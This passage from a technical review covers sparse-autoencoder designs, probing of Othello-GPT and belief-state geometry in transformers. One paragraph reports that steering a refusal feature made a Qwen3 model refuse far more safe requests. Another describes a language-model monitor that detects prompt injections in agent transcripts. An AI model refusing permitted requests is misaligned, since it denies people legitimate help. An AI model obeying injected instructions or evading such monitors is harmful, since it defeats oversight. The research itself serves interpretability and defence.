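The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). It differs from the input by 0.5 and 0.3, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Adding the penalty of 1.5 gives a total loss of 1.84. With offsets of zero, units 1 and 2 would be active at 2 and 0.3 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the penalty would bring the total loss to 2.3. Training therefore favors the less accurate reconstruction because its total loss is lower.

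In large SAEs, many units go dead during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that this could happen to up to 90% of units. They reduced the problem by initializing each encoder row to its unit's direction and by adding a small loss term that trains dead units to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

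### How the variants keep few units active

In the example, the L1 penalty removed the stray 0.3 but also shrank a true strength of 2 to 1.5. Newer designs determine which units are active separately from how active they are.

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because $k$ sets the sparsity, the main loss is only the reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead gave each unit a threshold $\theta_i$. Its function, JumpReLU, keeps values above the threshold and sets the rest to zero. The loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active unit, regardless of how strong its activation is.

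These designs behave differently near zero. Suppose the second entry of $h$ stays at 0.8 while the first rises. The encoder offsets are set to zero in the JumpReLU and TopK columns.

| First entry of $h$ | Unit 1, ReLU with offset −0.5 | Unit 1, JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | Unit 1, TopK with $k = 1$ | Unit 2, TopK with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.8 |
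| 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

With ReLU, the strength rises continuously from zero, while with JumpReLU it jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the threshold. With TopK, unit 1 turns on abruptly at 0.8 only because that is where it overtakes unit 2, which drops to zero at the same point even though its own input hasn't changed. A TopK feature for German could therefore turn off in the German passage from the first section at a token where $k$ other features are stronger, and turn back on at the next token.

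The position of a JumpReLU threshold also depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for each active unit. A small change in the threshold leaves most activations unchanged, so the loss provides no gradient for training it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold settles where activating the unit reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average. In the example, including a unit at strength $z$ reduces the squared error by $z^2$, so the threshold is 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.25 and 1 when $\lambda$ is 1, even though the language model is the same in both cases.

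A jump in a JumpReLU or TopK feature is therefore not evidence of a boundary in the language model. Likewise, a smooth rise in a ReLU feature is not evidence against a boundary, because a ReLU encoder's output never jumps, even if the network's later layers respond abruptly.

TopK also keeps the same number of units active for every token, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. If the limit averages one unit per token and two tokens have the values (2.0, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.3), the first token keeps both units and the second keeps none. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number of active units per token ranged from one to more than 80, with the smallest counts mostly at the marker that opens a text. After training, a single threshold shared by all units replaces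 the selection across the batch, so the finished SAE works like JumpReLU and its feature values jump in the same way.

Hard thresholds set small activations to zero, which can make features more specific with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that features match their labels less well when they are weakly active. For instance, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. But Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model could be using these weak activations to represent low confidence or related ideas.

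### Nested dictionaries

All of these designs reward the SAE for using few units, which can damage general features. Suppose a language model represents "female name" with one direction, $p$, and "Lily" with a perpendicular one, $q$, both of length 1, so that the token "Lily" has the activation $p + q$. An SAE could have one unit for each direction and use both on this token. Or it could replace the "Lily" unit with a "female name and Lily" unit whose direction is $p + q$ (left longer than 1 to keep the arithmetic simple), and keep the "female name" unit inactive whenever the name is Lily. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one unit instead of two.

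Researchers call this feature absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found this case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 units, one unit responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit did not respond to Lily, because a specialised unit did. A general feature can also split up entirely, for example when separate units for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single unit for punctuation marks. A state feature for German could develop similar gaps wherever a more specific unit covers the token, and its trace would then look like a series of changes.

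A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, discourages absorption by requiring small parts of the dictionary to work on their own. Its loss adds up several reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units alone and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of increasing sizes. (A term for dead units is left out here.) In the Lily example, let the sizes be 1 and 2, with the "female name" unit first. If that unit is silent on "Lily", the one-unit reconstruction misses the whole of $p + q$, a squared error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction misses only $q$, an error of 1. Both solutions have zero error with two units, so the nested loss favours keeping the general feature intact, provided one more active unit costs less than 1.

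On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction. Google DeepMind adopted the technique for Gemma Scope 2 and credits it with resolving certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope. In the release's technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues are more cautious and list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open question. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

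### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \hat y(h) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input and $\hat y(h)$ is the transcoder's sum of active directions. A sparsity rule again limits how many are active. The features describe updates to the residual stream. These updates can repeat at every token while the text stays the same, as with the German neuron. If researchers hold attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear, so they can trace chains of features through the network. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path, $W_{\text{skip}}h$, to the prediction, so the sparse features can describe the rest of the computation.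 McDougall and colleagues found that this path improved predictions at a given level of sparsity.

Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared 13 open transcoders with the MLPs they imitate. In the late layers of the Gemma models, features whose input and output weights both matched one neuron made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, and the share was higher in larger models. These features accounted for well over half of all feature activity. Transcoders also captured some things that single neurons did not. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

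A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several places in a network. Each unit has one strength but a separate direction for each place, so a feature that persists through many layers needs one unit rather than one per layer. In Gemma Scope 2, crosscoders span four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through the model. Each of their units reads from a single layer and can contribute to the reconstruction of that layer and later ones. A crosscoder can also span different models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trained crosscoders with 73,728 units on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to study what chat training changes. A cross-layer transcoder combines the crosscoder and transcoder designs, predicting the outputs of many MLPs from their inputs.

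A crosscoder feature that contributes at all four layers persists through much of the network's processing of one token, but it may be inactive at the next token.

### What large dictionaries have found

Dictionaries have grown from thousands of units to millions, and since 2024 several groups have published sets of them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent set for chat versions of Qwen3.

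| Work | Language model | Units per dictionary | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | L1 penalty |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | L1 penalty, under 300 active on average |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, one late layer | 16 million | TopK |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all layers | About 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, targets of 10 to 150 active |
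| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters, all layers | About 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, 50 or 100 active |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | About 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU, targets of 80 or 160 active |

The largest single dictionaries in the table date from 2024, but Gemma Scope 2 is far broader, with more than a trillion trained parameters in total. Google DeepMind said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

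Bricken and colleagues showed that an SAE could find interpretable features in a very small model. Templeton and colleagues then found features for famous people, cities, security flaws in code, and deception in a commercial model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Nearly all of the strongest activations of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge came from references to the bridge.

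Some of these features also affect behaviour. When a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen team ranked the active SAE features by strength, found one for Chinese near the top and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English. He et al. made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe, by adding the direction of a refusal feature to its activations. On one test set, its refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe requests and from 3% to 52% for safe ones.

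How much of a model these dictionaries capture depends on the measure. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but 65% of the units in the largest were dead, compared with 7% in the 16-million-unit SAE of Gao and colleagues. Additional active units sometimes explain only a little more of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The one with an average of 38 active units left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with 76 left 18.6%.

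A more demanding test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and runs the rest of the language model on them. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2 on another common scale, where deleting the activations scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 100. The 10% figure is more informative, because deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores high by comparison.

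### What the objective rewards

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately using few active units. The loss doesn't measure whether those units are meaningful, so researchers look for their meaning afterwards. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, but a lower loss can't always mean better features. As Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE with infinitely many units could assign one to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit per token, but reveal no structure. SAEs with similar scores may also learn different features, a caution given in the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

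The standard loss also doesn't measure whether the network uses what the SAE reconstructs. Reconstructing a high-variance direction that has no effect on the output lowers the loss more than reconstructing a low-variance direction that determines the next word. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch between reconstruction accuracy and effect on predictions in transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a linear correction to their combined output. This reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, but it preserved the language model's predictions better. Some of what the transcoders had learned to reconstruct therefore had no effect on the model's behaviour.

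Bricken and colleagues note that because the training loss doesn't measure how the language model uses a feature, the feature's effect on the output can serve as an independent check. McDougall and colleagues gave up some of that independence for a few of their SAEs by also penalising changes in the language model's predictions during a short final stage of training.

The loss also doesn't depend on the order of tokens in the training data, because it is an average over single tokens. The activations still contain information about earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues show that the BatchTopK objective amounts to treating feature strengths at different tokens as independent draws.

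This can hide weak states, though it doesn't favour change features as such. Suppose the residual stream contains "German" at strength 0.4 for forty tokens and "a quotation opens here" at strength 2 for one token, each in its own perpendicular direction, and the penalty is 0.25 per active unit. Including the German unit would reduce the squared error by 0.4² = 0.16 at each token, less than the penalty, so the SAE leaves it out all forty times. The quotation unit reduces the error by 4, so the SAE includes it. Over the whole passage, the missing German signal adds 6.4 to the squared error, more than the quotation unit removes. But the SAE weighs error against penalty separately at each token, so a signal's duration doesn't affect whether it is included. At strength 0.6, the German unit would reduce the error by 0.36 per token and stay on throughout.

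## The case that features report states

The next token in a text often depends on conditions that began much earlier. After a full stop, the most likely next word depends on the language, the topic and who is speaking, and a closing bracket is likely only if an earlier bracket is still open. Training rewards a language model for good predictions, so the model should learn to infer these conditions and keep them available at every token where they matter. A feature that represents one of these conditions would then be a state feature.

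The weak point in this argument is that a model might predict the next token almost as well by learning thousands of links between it and the last few tokens, without representing any lasting condition. This is hard to check in ordinary text, because nobody has a complete record of which conditions hold at each token. So researchers have trained networks on games and simple random processes, where they know the true state at every step.

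### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played where is not enough to work out which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, never the board or the rules. After training, it ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

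To find out whether the network tracked the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, against about 25% on an untrained network. The network seemed to encode the board, but not as directions in activation space.

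Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% with the original labels.

| Event | Player to move next | Disc's colour | Disc in the relative code | Just flipped? |
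|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black places the disc | White | Black | Yours | No |
| White plays elsewhere | Black | Black | Mine | No |
| Black plays elsewhere | White | Black | Yours | No |
| White flips the disc | Black | White | Yours | Yes |
| Black plays elsewhere | White | White | Mine | No |

A black disc is "mine" on half the turns and "yours" on the other half, so a direction for "mine" cannot also be a direction for "black".

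The table also shows that a state can change often. The disc stays black for three moves while its relative label alternates, and the label stays the same only when the disc changes colour. "Mine" is still a state feature, because it describes the board relative to the player about to move, which determines the legal moves. Someone who judged features only by how long they stay active might mistake it for a change feature.

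"Empty" behaves more like the state feature in the German example, since a square stays empty until someone plays there and is never empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares the players have used. After that step, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

### A board on which nothing flips

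A probe can score well even if the network has computed little, because most of the answer may already be in the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) measured how much of the Othello board can be predicted without working out any flips. The baseline classifier was given, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The classifier was right about 80% of the time overall, but only about 65% of the time on occupied squares.

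Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The 1 is perfect accuracy, which is possible here because the moves determine the board completely.

| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline without flips | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 74% | 80% | None (below the baseline) |
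| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks flips, even though its 74% accuracy is far above the 46% expected from guessing. The linear probe in the relative code gives strong evidence that it does. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier studies did, which probably lowered the probes' scores. But a baseline that made rough guesses about flips would score higher, so less of the probes' accuracy would count as evidence that the network tracks them.

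### Editing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe might read information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then let the network finish its computation. They compared the moves it then predicted with the legal moves on the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues did the same by simply adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to the residual stream. They counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out. Its predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors against the altered board without the edit and 0.10 with it, slightly fewer than the 0.12 with the method of Li and colleagues. Erasing a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results answer the objection for Othello-GPT, because they show that the network uses the directions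 the probe found in the way their labels suggest.

The network doesn't rely exclusively on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, starting around the middle of the game. Most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, leaving 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network combines the board with shortcuts.

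How far a network tracks states also depends on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. That network could accept a next move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

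SAEs have been less successful than probes at recovering the board state. The forum post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search for single SAE features that could each identify the state of one square. The search found such features for only 33 of the 192 combinations of square and state. This is a strict test, since several features could describe a square together. But the network clearly has directions for these states, so the absence of a matching SAE feature is poor evidence that a network doesn't represent something.

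### Discs that have just flipped

The same network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify these discs, and it reached an F1 score of 97%. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of the discs to see whether the network would behave as if that disc had kept its colour. Errors measured against the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is weaker than that of editing the board directly, but it shows that the network uses this information too.

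Flips are the differences between one board and the next, but the network can't work out the board by starting from the opening position and applying each set of flips in turn. Nanda and colleagues point out that a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It more likely works out much of the board afresh at each move and uses the latest flips as one ingredient. Cao and colleagues describe a finding by Lin and colleagues that fits this explanation. A neuron in an early MLP fires after a move that traps discs, and its output updates the network's representation of those discs.

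*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found a similar mix when it applied dictionary learning to the output of each attention module and MLP. Features in the first layers responded to the current move, sometimes together with the disc it flipped, as in "current move at a-4 flipping the piece above". Middle layers had many features for the owner of a square, and later layers had features for empty squares and legal moves. In this network, features for events come early and seem to help build features for states.

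Changes in the whole activation can also help distinguish illegal moves from legal ones. Cao and colleagues measured how much Othello-GPT's activation changed between successive moves, and compared the steps before a given move with those after it. After an illegal move, the steps tended to become shorter, relative to what is normal at that stage of a legal game. Given one illegal and one legal move picked at random, this measure ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the steps between SAE feature strengths instead, with the best of eight SAE designs, raised the figure to about 75%. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, so this signal is much weaker than the probes for the board.

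### Beliefs about a hidden source

The moves in Othello determine the state exactly, but ordinary text usually leaves the state uncertain, so a good predictor should track the probabilities of the possible states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this, using sequences from sources with hidden states.

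One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, named after what it will produce next. An observer who joins partway through has to infer the current state from the tokens. If $\eta$ is the observer's list of probabilities for the states, then after token $x$ the list becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

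The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the chance that a source in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
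| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The best prediction for the next token is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1". But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began "0, 1", and has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 if it began "1, 0". An observer who kept only the next-token prediction would therefore lose information it needs to predict the token after that.

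These lists of probabilities are called belief states. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. For another three-state source, the points that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this source, used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activations onto the triangle, and found the same fractal. When they shuffled the belief states so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the regression mapped every activation to the centre, so the method doesn't create the pattern by itself.

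A third source had 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). If the network represented only its next prediction, belief states that give the same prediction would share a location. The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to see the close match with belief states, because the network can drop distinctions before its final layer if they don't affect the next token.

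*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that prediction leads to this geometry because two contexts with nearby belief states must have similar futures. In work closer to real language, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives language models sequences from hidden sources and compares the models with predictors that use only the last few tokens, a shortcut that the argument for states has to rule out.

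*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in documents by steering the model that wrote them. A linear map could recover an ideal observer's probabilities, with some noise, from the residual stream of a student model that never had access to the steered model. A control model that had seen all eight states equally often did almost as well, with an $R^2$ about 0.08 lower. The paper attributes that difference to the student's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. So most of the score could come from recognising the current state from recent text, and only a small part from tracking how states follow one another.

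Belief states support the idea that networks track conditions, but a belief can shift with every token as evidence accumulates, even while the source stays in the same state. Regression also doesn't show that the network uses the map it reveals, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT did show that the model uses its representation of the board.

### How long a feature's signal lasts

In ordinary text, the persistence measure that Luo and colleagues introduced can at least show whether a feature's signal lasts. They applied it to SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Let $p^{(t)}$ be the dot product of the activation at token $t$ with the feature's direction, and $\bar p$ its average over all tokens. The feature's persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

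$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p^{(t+\tau)} \mid \text{active at } t\big] - \bar p}{\mathbb{E}\big[p^{(t)} \mid \text{active at } t\big] - \bar p}$$

If the dot product averages 2 overall, 10 when the feature is active and 6 sixteen tokens later, then $R(16) = 4/8 = 0.5$.

Some persistence could come from grammar and phrasing within a sentence, so Luo and colleagues also measured it in text made of sentences from different documents. Persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in real documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the shuffled text. By those formulas, about 26% of the persistence at one token remains after 64 tokens in a real document, compared with 2 or 3% in shuffled text. The network's activations therefore carry information about the wider document along these directions.

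However, feeding the previous token's feature strengths back into the SAE removed less than 1% of the reconstruction error, and strengths from more distant tokens helped even less.

Luo and colleagues then built persistence into the SAE. In a Persistent SAE, each feature has a running value $h$ that combines its previous value with its strength $a$ at the current token:

$$h^{(t)} = \lambda\, h^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\, a^{(t)}$$

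The decoder reconstructs the activation from $h$. Training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each feature, between 0 and 0.999. If a feature stops firing, its $h$ is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each token, so it halves after $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | Median feature, Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
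| 0.90 | 7 | Illustration |
| 0.92 | 8 | Slowest example feature listed for Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.99 | 69 | Illustration |
| 0.999 | 693 | Upper limit |

Most features' running values therefore decay very quickly. Even at the 95th percentile in Pythia-160M, a feature's running value loses more than half its size at every token unless the feature fires again. Starting $\lambda$ at different values in training made little difference. The values decayed more slowly in larger models, but even in Pythia-12B the median $\lambda$ was only 0.34, a half-life of less than one token.

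The few slow features are still informative. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token, measuring its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the slowest 1% of features scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for the whole dictionary. The slow features included ones for cosmology and ethnic conflict, while the fast ones responded to things like the phrase "all of" or the start of an SQL command.

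Some of this steadiness comes from the averaging, not the network. On one joined text, the slow features' strengths at single tokens were barely more alike within a subject than between subjects, with average similarities of 0.17 and 0.14. Averaging the strengths into running values widened this gap from 0.03 to 0.57. Averaging also helps ordinary SAEs. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.9 for every feature of a BatchTopK SAE raised the subject probe's AUC on the full dictionary from 0.79 to 0.91, but made the reconstruction much worse. A topic may therefore show up as many brief signals that add up over a passage, without any single feature staying on throughout.

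Slow features also affected a model's judgement. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to monitor records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in an email or web page). A probe on fast features detected the injection well where it ended but fell towards chance further on, while slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. The running values have half-lives of only a few tokens, so they can't have carried the signal that far alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same features also kept firing because the model still carried the earlier context. At every distance tested, pushing the activation along a direction built from slow features made the monitor more likely to answer that it had seen an injection. This is evidence that the monitor uses the signal, but not that the original agent did.

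### Features trained to hold steady

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs miss lasting conditions because their training treats tokens as unrelated. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and add a loss that encourages these features to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens.

Similarity alone would be easy to achieve with features that never change, so the loss also compares texts. Suppose a batch contains two texts. If the high-level features at a token have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with those at the previous token and 0.1 with those from the other text, one term of the loss is

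$$-\ln\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}} \approx 0.37$$

If the features are equally similar to both, the term rises to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The SAE does best with features that change little within a text and differ between texts.

The resulting high-level features were better than those of ordinary SAEs at identifying a question's subject, and the other 80% of features specialised in grammar. When Bhalla and colleagues used only a penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, the features became worse at identifying both the subject and the question that a token came from. In texts joined from several sources, the strongest features mostly switched at the joins, but some kept firing well into the next, unrelated text. Such a feature may accurately reflect information the model still carries from the earlier text, even though it misdescribes the current text.

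Adding these high-level features to a model's activations also changed the meaning of its text more coherently than adding ordinary SAE features, which tended to make the model repeat particular words. The steadiness of the high-level features is weaker evidence, because the features were trained to be steady. Luo and colleagues found no clear difference between the high-level and low-level groups in how long the signal along each feature's direction persisted.

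Ordinary SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens don't necessarily report states, because a feature can be active often without staying active for long. Over 80 tokens, a feature that is on for the last 40 has the same density as one that is on at every second token, but the first switches once and the second 79 times. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage of Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the strongest features of a Matryoshka SAE were active in all three, fluctuated from token to token, and gave little sign of where one text ended and the next began.

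Dense features also use up the sparsity budget. With a budget of 20 features per token, ten that are active everywhere would take half of it. Persistent SAEs avoid this by limiting only the new strengths at each token, about 22 on average, and letting the running values accumulate. Around 500 of those values are above zero at a typical token, but most are small leftovers. On Pythia-160M, reconstructing from only the 20 largest lowered the share of variance explained from 93.3% to 92.1%. Whether a feature counts as "still on" can therefore depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

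## The case that features report changes

Attention lets a language model read its activations at earlier tokens, so at token 60 of the example text it only has to work out what that token adds, not work out from scratch that the passage is German. In one version of the case for change features, most features therefore carry what is new at the current token, much as a ganglion cell passes on the error in a guess about brightness.

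The other version of the argument is that a feature inside a layer is best described by the update it adds to the residual stream, because the layer affects the rest of the network only through such updates.

Both versions are plausible. Othello-GPT uses a direction for discs that have just flipped, and most features in a Persistent SAE have half-lives of less than one token. But evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the other, because Pythia-70M's German neuron writes an update at every token of a passage even when the language never changes.

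### Features as changes to the output

The layer version is at its strongest in a network's last layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with only one layer, so the output of its MLP goes straight to the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Let $d_i$ be the direction of SAE feature $i$ among the MLP's neurons. One matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, turns neuron activity into an update to the residual stream, and another, $W_U$, turns the stream into logits. Apart from a rescaling step before $W_U$, a feature with strength $a_i$ changes the logits by

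$$a_i v_i, \qquad v_i = W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

The list $v_i$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every text. Suppose its entry is 1.5 for "dataset" and 0 for "dog". At strength 2, the feature adds $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ to the logit of "dataset", which multiplies the odds of "dataset" relative to "dog" by $e^3 \approx 20$.

A feature that fires on "the" in machine learning papers can be described as a detector for "the" in that kind of text, or as an update that makes words like "dataset" and "classifier" more probable, which the model applies wherever such words are likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues mostly describe features by their inputs, though they note that every feature in a one-layer model is also an "action feature", one that affects the model's output.

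The second description makes sense of something that otherwise looks odd. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the", and it is hard to see why a small network would need so many detectors for one word. These are four of them:

| Units in the dictionary | Where the feature fires | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
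| 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | "the" in abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | "the" in gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Almost any noun can follow "the", and the likely nouns depend on the topic. Each set of likely nouns requires a different change to the logits, and therefore a different direction. A larger dictionary can hold more of these directions, which is why the single mathematical feature splits into several specialised ones.

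Describing a feature by its update can also explain where else it fires. The mathematical feature in the smallest dictionary also fires on "special" and "this" when they come before a mathematical noun. Those activations are mistakes if the feature detects "the", but we should expect them if it raises the probability of mathematical nouns.

Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits, gives a similar example. In a dictionary of 4,096 units, one feature fires mainly on letters in base64 text and another mainly on digits. Both favour roughly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives digits much less weight, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another.

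The labels people give such features depend partly on the text they search for examples. One feature fires on "the" in materials science writing and raises the logits of words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering". Because the training text contains many scientific papers, this update is most often useful there. In a collection without physics papers, the feature's strongest examples would differ, even though its effect on the logits would be the same.

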